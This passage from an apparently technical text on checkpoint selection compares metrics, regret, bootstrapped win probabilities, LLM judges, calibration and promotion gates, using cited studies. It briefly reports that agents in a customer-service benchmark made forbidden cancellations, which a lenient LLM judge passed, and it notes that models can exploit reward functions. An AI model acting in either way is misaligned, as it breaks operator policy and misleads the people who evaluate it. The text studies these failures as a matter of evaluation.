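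τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Ties need an adjusted formula, but A, B and C have none.

| | Tool use | Truthfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Tool use | | 1 | −0.33 |
| Truthfulness | | | −0.33 |

Candidates ranked by reasoning score come out A, B, C, and ranked by tool-use score they come out C, B, A. The choice of score therefore matters when picking among these three. But the reversal is weak evidence that reasoning and tool use conflict in general, because two random rankings of three candidates are exact opposites one time in six.

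The size of the Pareto front also measures conflict between the metrics. If only one checkpoint is on the front, it is at least as good as every other on every score, so the laboratory has nothing to trade off. Here all three candidates are on the front, which is unremarkable with four metrics. If each metric ranked three candidates at random, an average of 2.7 would be on the front. With 20 candidates the average would be about 11, so a front of three would show considerable agreement among the metrics.

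### Regret

If *s*ᵢ is the score on metric *i*, the regret of choosing checkpoint X is

regretᵢ(X) = highest available *s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ(X).

| Checkpoint chosen | Reasoning | Tool use | Truthfulness | Refusal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Incumbent | 12 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

A has 12 points of regret on truthfulness because it scored 62 and C scored 74. Eight of those points are a loss relative to the incumbent, and the other 4 are an improvement that the laboratory could have had from C. B has 8 points of regret on reasoning even though it scored 4 points higher than the incumbent. The audit should show both regret and the change from the incumbent, because losing a capability that users already have is usually worse than missing a possible gain.

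B has the lowest worst-case regret, although it ranks first only on refusal. A laboratory that does not know which capability will matter most could reasonably choose B.

### A good ranking with a poor winner

Kendall's τ gives every pair of candidates the same weight. Suppose two metrics rank ten checkpoints the same way, except that the top two are swapped. Of the 45 pairs, 44 are in the same order, so τ is 0.96. τ is the same whether the top two are 0.1 points apart or 20 points apart, but the regret could be 200 times as large in the second case.

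Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, compared methods for choosing among 43 vision-language models, which relate images to text. Each method tried to pick the best model for a new task without testing any of them on it, using the models' scores on other tasks and descriptions of the new one. For recognising German traffic signs, two of the methods performed as follows.

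| Method | Models from the true top five in its own top five | τ | Regret of its first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAB | 3 | 1 | 8.73 points |
| TC-ESR | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This version of τ covers only the models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five. SWAB ranked its three shared models in the right order, but its first choice was still 8.73 points less accurate than the best model. TC-ESR, which Kwon and colleagues designed, ranked the best model first but missed the other four in the true top five. Its τ is 0 by convention because its list shared fewer than three models with the true list.

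The restricted formula makes the contrast sharper than a full ranking would, but the case was not isolated. Across 22 tasks, the method with the higher τ picked the worse model in 43.1% of the comparisons without ties. A laboratory with a few checkpoints can calculate τ over all of them, but it should check regret before deciding that a disagreement is harmless.

Average regret can also mislead. TC-ESR's average was 2.45 points lower than that of the best earlier method, but leaving out one task, detecting eye disease in retinal scans, shrinks the lead to 0.30 points. An audit should therefore list the regret on each metric separately.

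The metrics may also have different scales. Kwon and colleagues divide regret by the range of the models' scores. They leave out unusually weak models because one very poor score, such as the failed checkpoint D's 60 for refusal, would widen the range and make every regret look small. The adjusted measure still depends on which models are in the pool, so fixed scales are safer here too.

### The probability of winning

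A winner on one set of test items might not win on another. Bootstrapping estimates how often this would happen. The laboratory draws items at random from its test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the original size. Some items will appear several times and others not at all. It then scores every checkpoint on the new set, notes the winner, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The share of sets on which a checkpoint wins is its estimated probability of winning. For two checkpoints,

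P(A beats B) = number of resampled sets on which A scores higher / number of resampled sets.

Each new set should contain the same items for every checkpoint, which preserves the benefit of a paired comparison.

Suppose the laboratory measured refusal with 200 harmful prompts, of which A refused 178, B 180 and C 168. If the three sets of answers were independent and ties were split equally, B would come first on about 62% of the resampled sets, A on 37% and C on less than 2%. The refusal test is therefore strong evidence against C, but it hardly separates A from B. A scores highest on reasoning and B on refusal, but that disagreement could easily be due to chance.

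Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, designed a selection process for this kind of uncertainty. Xu and Li work at Meta, where Salas also used to work. They used about 2,400 examples to compare versions of a model that answers questions about photographs, many of which contained text. A language model acted as judge, and the process used more resource-intensive comparisons only where less intensive ones were inconclusive.

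- The judge scores each checkpoint's answers separately, and the laboratory drops the clearly weaker checkpoints.
- The judge sees the answers of four to six remaining checkpoints together and ranks them for each question.
- The judge compares the closest candidates two at a time.
- People check a small number of cases in which the resampled probability is close to 50% or varies a lot.

Xu and colleagues repeatedly tested the checkpoints on random subsets of 500 to 800 examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of the top-ranked checkpoint was 0.38 with separate scores, 0.82 with joint ranking and 0.89 with the final two-way comparisons. Separate scores did badly because the judge gave similar marks to most good answers and different marks to correct answers that differed only in wording.

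They also proposed a score that takes account of a checkpoint's bad answers as well as its typical ones:

*S* = P₅₀ − β(P₅₀ − P₂₀) + γ(P₈₀ − P₅₀).

P₅₀ is the checkpoint's median mark, and P₂₀ and P₈₀ are the marks below which 20% and 80% of its answers fall. The weight β sets the penalty for a poor lower end, and γ sets the bonus for a strong upper end. Replacing the mean with this score raised ranking stability from 0.76 to 0.85.

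Removing photographs whose text even people could not read also reduced the share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between subsets, from 32.5% to 11.2%. Leaving these photographs out makes sense for measuring how well a model reads, because nobody can mark an answer about illegible text. But it also removes the cases that show whether a model reports that it cannot read something, which a laboratory may want to measure under truthfulness.

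These figures probably understate how stable a decision on the full test set would be. If the researchers drew each subset without repeats, its score varied around the full-set score by about 1.4 to 1.9 times the full set's sampling error. A stable decision can also be wrong, since a judge with a fixed bias can pick the same wrong checkpoint every time. Xu and colleagues conclude that the full process agrees best with human judgement, but give no figures for that agreement.

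### Two graders of one capability

If one model wins on reasoning and another on truthfulness, the laboratory has to decide which capability it values more. But some disagreements about the winner arise because two graders score the same capability differently, and then the laboratory first has to find out which grader is right.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests and can change a company's database. Im ran 2,160 simulated conversations, set at an airline and a shop. The benchmark checks the final database and the agent's required actions against a known correct answer. Im also had a language model read each conversation and judge whether the agent had succeeded, as companies often do when they have no answer key.

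The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. Running the same judge more often would not have resolved such a consistent difference.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations and settled their disagreements. The benchmark's scoring matched their labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 81.8% of cases, compared with 58.4% for the judge. In 11 of the conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The judge passed all 11 of these conversations, which the benchmark had failed. A simple program caught them all by checking only whether the task called for a change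 and whether the agent had made one.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. When it was also given the company's policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct. A laboratory that changed its judge's instructions between testing the incumbent and the candidate could easily mistake such a shift in scores for a change in the model.

None of the four graders that Im applied to every conversation did better at judging whether the agent had complied with policy than calling every conversation compliant. The two people also found this question hard, giving the same answer only 74.2% of the time even after they agreed on a clearer criterion and judged again. When this happens, a laboratory should define the capability more precisely before it looks for a better grader.

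A lenient grader doesn't always change the winner, but it makes the winner harder to identify. Suppose checkpoint X succeeds on 80% of tasks and Y on 70%, and the grader passes every success and 92% of failures. X then scores 98.4% and Y 97.6%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 0.8, and detecting it would take about 16 times as many tasks as detecting the original gap. If the grader instead passed 97% of Y's failures, perhaps because Y writes more politely, Y would score 99.1% and win.

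Auditors can distinguish the two kinds of disagreement by using at least two graders for each important capability. If graders for the same capability pick different winners, the laboratory should compare both graders with human labels before treating the result as a trade-off between capabilities.

### Recording the decision

The record should let someone else reconstruct the choice. For the four checkpoints, it might include the rule the laboratory set before testing, which made reasoning the primary objective and protected the other three scores with two-point margins, and the resulting choice, B. It would also include the checkpoints that would have won on a single score (A on reasoning, C on tool use and on truthfulness) and B's largest regret, which was 8 points on reasoning.

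It should also include the evidence that the gate used. In some of Im's conversations, a separate check reviewed each database change before the agent made it. In one, the check kept rejecting a valid change to an order because it could not confirm the order's status. The log showed that the check read only the first 800 characters of each message and that the status appeared at character 950, which a success rate alone would not have revealed.

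Verma keeps such details in a "run manifest", a file attached to every checkpoint and every reported number. It lists the software versions, the random seeds, the path to the raw results, and digital fingerprints of the test script and the template that formats the model's input. An unresolved discrepancy shows why this is needed. Two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. The agent ranked first among the compared versions both times, but Verma does not know which average is right and bases no claim on either.

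### Promotion gates

Verma uses the term "promotion gates" for the release conditions described earlier under minimum thresholds. Developers write the limits into the manifest and have a program apply them. Failing a condition does not always mean rejection.

| Condition | If the checkpoint does not meet it |
|---|---|
| It beats the starting model by more than the expected noise | Do not promote it |
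| The test has at least 500 items | Test again |
| The starting model took the test under the same script | Block it |
| Its rewards still vary between attempts | Block it |
| It has not drifted too far from the starting model | Block it if the high drift comes with a gain in the test score |
| No more than about 5% of its outputs are malformed | Block it |
| Its outputs are varied enough (entropy) | Run a further test for regressions |

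The lenient treatment of entropy comes from experience with the COMBO run. Verma stopped it at around step 50 because its entropy was low. Its accuracy on the held-out problems was 58.6% at that point, and after a restart it rose to 65.3% by step 70.

The first condition compares the checkpoint with the starting model, so a checkpoint worse than the one in use could pass. The table also lists no protected capabilities beyond well-formed output. A laboratory that adopts these gates should add a comparison with the checkpoint in use and protect other capabilities.

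### Applying the gate to past claims

Verma also turned the book's standards on its own earlier findings, a practice it calls retroactive gating. The main standard was the number of training runs needed to support a claim that one method beats another. If repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of σ, and the claimed difference is Δ, the number of runs needed for each method is about

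*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If σ is five points, detecting a five-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 98. Claims about training methods require these repeated runs. A gate that chooses between saved checkpoints does not, because the laboratory will release those particular weights and not the result of another run.

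The review upheld the finding that accuracy on school mathematics problems levelled off around step 50, an effect far larger than the noise. It strengthened the finding that updating all of a model's weights had damaged its ability to reason at length. Verma withdrew the claim that training with weights compressed to four bits was as good as training with the usual 16, because it came from a single run. Verma argues for marking such retractions openly instead of editing the old number away, so that readers can see which claims held up when tested.

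However, the book's record of the withdrawn claim is confused. A later chapter says that four-bit training does match 16-bit training, and that the claim to withdraw was a single-run result favouring 16 bits. Repeated tests on one set of competition problems gave averages of 52.5% for four bits and 50.0% for 16. But Verma puts the uncertainty of a 30-question test at 18 points either way. Failing to find a difference with so few questions is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. A retraction should state the exact claim, the date and the new evidence.

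A laboratory can review its past promotions in the same way. If it had once promoted A on reasoning alone, rerunning the decision with truthfulness protected would reveal the 8-point loss. Undoing the promotion might no longer be practical if later versions descend from A, but the laboratory could restore 70 as the reference for truthfulness. It should apply the new standard to every past promotion, because choosing which to review would bring back the bias the audit is meant to remove.

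## How often checkpoint rankings disagree

Two metrics often pick different checkpoints from the same training run. Usually several checkpoints are almost equally good, so tiny differences decide which one ranks first. In the largest study below, selecting by the quality of a model's probabilities gave a different checkpoint from selecting by accuracy in 264 of the 391 runs that offered a choice, but average accuracy on new data barely changed.

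### Accuracy and reliability in 540 runs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied image classifiers that must work on a kind of picture absent from their training data. For example, a classifier might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs and guitars, then have to recognise dogs and guitars in sketches. The researchers did nine runs for each combination of three datasets, five training methods and four choices of which kind of picture to hold back. Each of the 540 runs produced 51 checkpoints, one before training and one after every 100 steps.

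A developer in this position cannot test on the unseen kind of picture, so the usual rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on new pictures of the familiar kinds. But accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. Two checkpoints that make the same mistakes have the same accuracy, even if one makes them with 99% confidence and the other with 40%.

Liu and colleagues used two measures of the quality of a model's probabilities, and lower is better on both. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Because −ln *p* is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%, log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Classwise calibration error compares the probabilities a model gives each category with how often that category is correct. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 70% on many pictures, about 70% of them should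 show dogs.

Their rule, accuracy-constrained selection, has three steps.

1. Find the highest accuracy on familiar kinds of picture and keep every checkpoint within a tolerance δ of it. The researchers set δ to 0.5 percentage points.
2. Rescale each error among the remaining checkpoints so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. Choose the checkpoint whose larger rescaled error is smallest. Break ties by higher accuracy, then by the earlier step.

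The following invented example shows the rule at work.

| Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error | Rescaled errors | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.0% | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 83.8% | 0.52 | 2.2 | 0.2 and 0.0 | **0.2** |
| 83.6% | 0.50 | 2.6 | 0.0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 83.2% | 0.45 | 2.0 | Outside the tolerance | – |

The first checkpoint has the highest accuracy, but the rule selects the second. The fourth has the lowest errors but is 0.8 points less accurate than the first.

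In 149 of the 540 real runs, only one checkpoint was within the tolerance, so the rule had to select the same checkpoint as accuracy. The other 391 runs had about five eligible checkpoints on average, and the rule selected a different checkpoint from accuracy in 264 of them. That is 67.5% of those 391 runs and 48.9% of all 540.

The 67.5% disagreement rate is less striking given that a checkpoint picked at random from the eligible sets would have differed from the most accurate one at most about 76% of the time, based on the sets' reported sizes. Among checkpoints within half a point of one another in accuracy, the most accurate is not much more likely than the others to have the best probabilities.

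Among eligible checkpoints, small differences in accuracy on familiar pictures also did not predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones well, with an average rank correlation between −0.05 and 0.14, depending on the dataset. The correlation between reliability on familiar and unfamiliar pictures was 0.51 on OfficeHome but only about 0.1 on the other two datasets.

### What the switch gained

Liu and colleagues chose the tolerance and the two errors using one dataset, PACS, then applied the rule to 360 runs on the other datasets. The table compares the checkpoints the rule chose with the most accurate checkpoints when both were tested on the unseen kind of picture.

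| Measure | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.21 points | −0.06 to +0.50 |
| Log loss | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |
| Classwise calibration error (× 100) | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |

On average, the rule improved the probabilities slightly, and its effect on accuracy is unclear. In 118 of the 540 runs, the rule's choice was less accurate on unseen pictures, and in 76 of those it was worse by at least one point. The tolerance limits the loss of accuracy only on familiar kinds of picture.

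Liu and colleagues prove that no rule based only on familiar pictures can guarantee choosing the best checkpoint for unfamiliar ones, unless the new pictures resemble the old in some known way. If two checkpoints give different answers to even one picture, the new data could consist entirely of that picture, with either answer correct, so either checkpoint could be the better one.

Even on familiar pictures, the tolerance applies to measured accuracy, which contains sampling error. The study proves that with probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy of every eligible checkpoint is no more than δ + 2*r* points below the best, where

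*r* = 100 × √[ln(2*T*/α) × (1/*n*₁ + … + 1/*n*_E) / (2*E*²)].

*T* is the number of checkpoints, *E* is the number of familiar kinds of picture, and each *n* is the number of test pictures of one kind. With 51 checkpoints, three kinds, 1,000 pictures of each and α = 5%, *r* is about 3.6, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 7.6 points. Real losses should usually be much smaller because the formula covers the worst case. Still, a test of this size cannot enforce a half-point tolerance.

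A laboratory that only wants better-calibrated confidence can use temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number. This changes the model's confidence but never its top answer. After Liu and colleagues applied it to both sets of chosen checkpoints, the reliability rule no longer had a meaningful advantage. Calibration of the top answer was almost identical, and the most accurate checkpoints did slightly better on the other two errors.

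Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also did better than choosing one. In a separate set of 180 OfficeHome runs, the averaged models reached 62.6% accuracy on the unseen kind of picture, compared with 61.0% for the reliability rule, and had lower errors. Some of the network's internal statistics had to be recalculated after averaging; without that step, accuracy fell to 48.4%.

### Why calibration alone picked an untrained model

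The accuracy requirement matters most when the second metric is calibration. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error, regardless of accuracy. They measured calibration by classwise error and by top-answer error, which compares the model's confidence in its first choice with how often that choice is right.

| Dataset | Metric used to choose | Runs in which it chose the checkpoint from before training | Accuracy on unseen kind | Accuracy when choosing by accuracy |
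|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Top-answer calibration | 94.4% | 2.6% | 60.9% |
| OfficeHome | Classwise calibration | 95.6% | 1.9% | 60.9% |
| PACS | Top-answer calibration | 7.8% | 73.6% | 80.7% |
| PACS | Classwise calibration | 41.1% | 52.2% | 80.7% |
| TerraIncognita | Top-answer calibration | 6.1% | 41.4% | 42.7% |
| TerraIncognita | Classwise calibration | 29.4% | 28.2% | 42.7% |

OfficeHome has 65 categories of everyday object. Before training on them, the model gives each category a probability of roughly 1 in 65 and is right about that often. Calibration measures only whether confidence matches accuracy, so the model gets an excellent score before it has learned anything about the task. The near-total collapse happened only on OfficeHome, but classwise calibration also did serious damage on the other two datasets.

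Log loss does not have this weakness, because a model that spreads its probability evenly assigns too little to the correct answer. Choosing checkpoints on log loss alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points on any dataset. A gate should therefore require a minimum accuracy whenever a model with low accuracy could score well on the other metric.

### Choosing a checkpoint or keeping the last one

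Language models show a similar pattern during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) covers 75 such runs with 1,038 checkpoints. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 points apart, so choosing well appears worthwhile.

One study compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The first picks the checkpoint with the lowest log loss on held-out example answers. The second has each checkpoint write its own answers and picks the one with the most correct. The third, which doesn't need correct answers, picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among all the checkpoints. A developer can also just keep the last checkpoint.

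On 60 runs in mathematics, with just over 300 validation examples, the methods gave these results on separate test questions.

| Method | Compared with log loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.71 points | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Most common answers | +0.85 points | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Log loss | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

On average, accuracy worked better than log loss for choosing a checkpoint, but neither method based on written answers clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by correct answers did better than keeping the last checkpoint in nine of the 19 combinations of model and training set-up, and worse in the other ten.

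The researchers fixed the procedure before training, then repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with common-sense questions. Choosing checkpoints by correct answers beat choosing by log loss by 1.05 points. It also beat using the last checkpoint by 0.09 points, but that difference is uncertain. In another test, on school mathematics with 1,024 validation questions, the lead over log loss was 0.45 points with an interval that included zero, so log loss is not always the worse guide.

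Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points ahead on the half used to choose it but 0.05 points ahead on the other, so much of its apparent advantage was luck. Different checkpoints must therefore often score highest on the two halves, even though the metric is the same.

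More validation data helped a little. When checkpoints were chosen by correct answers, going from 32 examples to just over 300 improved the result by 0.32 points in mathematics, and going from 32 to 1,024 improved it by 0.87 points on common-sense questions. A developer who cannot run a test that large has little reason to choose an earlier checkpoint over the last one.

### When the metric also stops training

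The choice of metric can affect which checkpoints exist as well as which one is selected. Many developers stop a run when a validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), then keep the best checkpoint so far. If that score stalls early, the run ends without producing later checkpoints.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared this practice with training for a fixed time and choosing a checkpoint afterwards. They used 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and varied the training loss, the validation score used for choosing, and the measure of final performance, such as accuracy.

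No validation score was best in every case. When training ran to the end, choosing a checkpoint by the metric used to judge final performance often worked as well as choosing by a loss, or better. When the same score also decided when to stop training, choosing by a loss could work better. A plausible reason is that accuracy can stay flat for several epochs while the loss is still falling, so a stopping rule based on accuracy ends training too soon.

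Apicella and colleagues measured each choice against the best test score of any checkpoint in the full run. Luck probably also explains part of the gap between the two, since the best score among many checkpoints tends to be too high. The comparison between validation scores is still useful because all of them are measured against the same inflated score.

### Familiar puzzles and new ones

A checkpoint that does best on familiar tasks may do worse on new ones. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three small models on puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the model must apply the rule to another grid. Programs could generate unlimited puzzles from each rule. The researchers tested the models on fresh puzzles from rules used in training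 and on ARC-AGI, a separate benchmark whose puzzles were new and generally harder.

The table uses runs that updated all of a model's weights to find the best epoch on familiar rules.

| Model | Best epoch on familiar rules | ARC-AGI score at that epoch | Best ARC-AGI score | Epoch of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 25 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 2.75% | 2.75% | 1 and 5 |
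| T5Gemma | 30 | 1.25% | 2.0% | 15 and 20 |

Performance on new puzzles clearly peaked before the familiar score in only one of the three models, T5Gemma. It peaked later in Qwen3, and in Qwen1.5-MoE one of its two equal peaks came at the same epoch. Nishat and colleagues write that the ARC-AGI scores "often peak before" the best familiar score, which somewhat overstates these results.

The scores are also very low. The benchmark has 400 puzzles, so T5Gemma's two scores mean it solved five and eight puzzles, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen3's gap is larger, four puzzles versus 14, but the researchers found the peak by looking through all the scores afterwards. The study does show that a model can solve half of the familiar puzzles and almost none of the new ones, so a gate that tests only familiar tasks would miss most of the information needed to judge transfer.

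### Paritok's five checkpoints

In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) describe choosing a checkpoint for release. Paritok is a model with four billion weights that shortens the files and program output a coding agent has to read. It learned by imitating text that a larger teacher model had shortened. For each segment of text, it can keep selected lines or drop the whole segment.

The developers tested the last five checkpoints on 100 segments from unfamiliar software projects. Bold marks the best result in each column.

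| Training step | Keep-or-drop decisions matching the teacher | Teacher's drops also dropped | Size after shortening | Similarity to teacher's text | Names, paths and similar details kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 47% | 29% | 23.3% | 30.1 | **39.9%** |
| 2,000 (released) | 49% | 24% | 23.6% | 34.2 | 38.3% |
| 2,200 | **50%** | **32%** | **22.1%** | 33.2 | 39.3% |
| 2,400 | 49% | 24% | 23.1% | 34.4 | 38.0% |
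| 2,538 (final) | **50%** | 20% | 25.0% | **34.8** | 38.2% |

Three of the five checkpoints lead at least one column outright, and the released one leads none. The differences are small, however. Scores in the first column span three points, and a score near 50% on 100 segments has a standard error of five. A program that never dropped anything would have matched 59% of the teacher's keep-or-drop decisions, more than any of the checkpoints did.

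Shi and Chen acknowledge that anyone going by these numbers would pick step 2,200, but they released step 2,000 because it was the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real workloads. They also rejected the final checkpoint because it shortened material at the top level of importance more than material at the next level down. The teacher's examples have the same fault, with the median segment keeping 38% of its length at the top level and 41% at the next, so the final checkpoint may simply have learned its training data well.

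It is sensible to choose among five nearly equal checkpoints by testing them on real workloads. A laboratory that plans to do this should include those tests in the gate from the start.

### One attempt or sixty-four

Training can raise a model's score on one metric and lower it on another, even when both use the same problems. In one of Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt by about two percentage points but lowered the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. A gate that used only the first metric would keep the trained model, while one that used only the second would go back to the starting model.

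As an extreme example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, it solves half the problems every time and the other half never. Its first-attempt score rises from 10% to 50%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts falls from 99.9% to 50%.

To estimate the second kind of score, a laboratory can make *n* attempts at a problem and count the *c* that succeed. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then estimated as

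1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The laboratory can reuse the same attempts for every value of *k* up to *n*. First-attempt success matters more to a user who sees one answer. The score over many attempts matters when a program can check the answers and keep a correct one.

### Comparisons across training methods and models

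The examples in this part compare separately trained models, which usually differ more than neighbouring checkpoints do. They show that the choice of metric can change which model ranks first, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens within one run.

Verma's comparison of five training methods, mentioned earlier for its incomplete logs, used a model with 30 billion weights, about three billion of them active at a time. One of the methods, GSPO, changes how the training software weighs each response. JITTER stops the model from relying too heavily on a few of its internal parts, and COMBO combines GSPO and JITTER.

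| Metric | Winner |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back problems at step 40 | COMBO |
| Highest training reward within 100 steps | GSPO |
| Highest sustained entropy | GSPO |

Verma argues, fairly, that the metrics measure different things, so none of these results is wrong. But the metrics do not deserve equal weight. A model with high entropy can still give wrong answers, and a model can earn a high training reward by exploiting the reward function. Verma ranks both metrics below held-out accuracy as evidence of ability. A laboratory that wants a model to solve new problems should not choose GSPO just because it wins on two of the three metrics.

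A seemingly technical change in scoring can matter, as an example from biology shows. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (Bisht and Agarwal, 2026) tested six models that predict how a drug changes the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, using drugs whose chemical structures were absent from training. One metric gave more weight to genes whose activity varies little. The other, the official metric of a prediction contest, gave more weight to the genes that each drug affects. Lower scores are better on both.

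| Model | First metric (rank) | Official metric (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network using chemical features | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Deep network that also uses data on similar drugs | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average of similar drugs | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model using chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model using structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
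| Average response to all training drugs | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

The winner on the first metric came fifth on the official one. The two metrics put nine of the 15 pairs of models in the same order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.2. A full reversal would give −1, so Bisht and Agarwal overstate the disagreement when they describe the rankings as almost reversed. The loss from choosing the wrong model was also moderate, since the fingerprint model still achieved nearly two thirds of the best model's improvement over the average response on the official metric.

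The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers scored the deep networks on two splits of the data under the official metric and five under the first. Even so, relying on the first metric could easily have led to the wrong choice. Bisht and Agarwal used it before the official weights were available, and concluded then that the simple linear model was best.

The ranking of the three puzzle-solving models also changed when Nishat and colleagues varied the number of solved examples in each prompt. With one example, T5Gemma led at 43.6%, followed by Qwen3 at 36.7% and Qwen1.5-MoE at 20.1%. With four, T5Gemma fell to last at 23.4%, behind Qwen3 at 51.9% and Qwen1.5-MoE at 30.6%. All the prompts used the same type of puzzle, so even "accuracy on grid puzzles" is too vague to determine which model is better.

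### Where the metrics agreed

Metrics agreed much more often when they measured nearly the same thing. In the table, "reliability rule" means the combination of log loss and classwise calibration described above, and every comparison with it uses the half-point tolerance.

| Study | Choices compared | Runs | Different checkpoint chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability rule and accuracy | 391 | 67.5% |
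| Liu and colleagues | Reliability rule and top-answer calibration | 391 | 52.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability rule and classwise calibration | 391 | 30.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability rule and log loss | 391 | 28.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability rule with and without a third error | 540 | 9.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two ways of combining the same two errors | 540 | 3.5% |
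| Chang and colleagues | Log loss on complete and shortened answers | 60 | 0% |

The rows with 391 runs exclude runs that had only one eligible checkpoint. In 198 of the 391 runs, the same checkpoint was best on both log loss and classwise calibration, so the laboratory did not have to trade one metric off against the other.

Different checkpoint choices also led to similar results. Liu and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy, log loss or calibration on unseen pictures whether they used the reliability rule, log loss alone or classwise calibration alone, so a laboratory could have used either of the two errors by itself.

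### Why there is no single disagreement rate

The percentages in the last table range from 0 to 67.5, mostly because some metrics are more closely related than others. Three other choices also affect the disagreement rate, and a laboratory can change that rate without changing any model.

A wider tolerance makes more checkpoints eligible, which gives the second metric more opportunities to disagree with the first. In Liu and colleagues' runs, an average of 1.3 checkpoints were eligible at a tolerance of 0.1 points, so the reliability rule usually had only one to select. The average rose to 3.9 at 0.5 points and 9.7 at one point.

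How often rankings disagree also depends on the spacing of checkpoints. Verma found that training reward lagged behind accuracy on held-back problems by roughly 50 to 100 steps. If a laboratory saves a checkpoint every 25 steps, the two metrics will tend to peak at different checkpoints. If it saves one every 500 steps, they may well peak at the same one. The harm from a disagreement can be more stable than the rate of disagreement. Chang and colleagues found that even after they removed many of the candidates, selecting by log loss still gave a worse checkpoint than taking the last one.

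Finally, noise can make tests disagree even when the checkpoints are equally good. If five checkpoints have the same true score and the top scorer on each of two independent tests is random, the tests will have different top scorers 80% of the time. With 51 checkpoints, this rises to 98%. Verma found that one checkpoint of a search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. The margin of error on the smaller test was about 16 points either way, more than most gaps between neighbouring checkpoints.

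A laboratory can estimate how much of the disagreement between its metrics is noise by splitting each test into random halves and counting how often the best checkpoint on one half differs from the best on the other. For example, the best checkpoint for accuracy might differ from the best for truthfulness in 65% of runs on half-sized tests. That is weak evidence of a trade-off if the two halves of the accuracy test give different winners in 60% of runs. It is stronger evidence if that rate is only 10% for both accuracy and truthfulness.

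## Combining several rewards during training

A checkpoint gate acts only after training has changed the model. But when a model trains on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and another for short answers, the training software has to combine the rewards at every step.

### From rewards to advantages

Many language models now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of rollouts for each question, often between 4 and 16, and the software scores them all. It then calculates each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

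*A*ⱼ = (*r*ⱼ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

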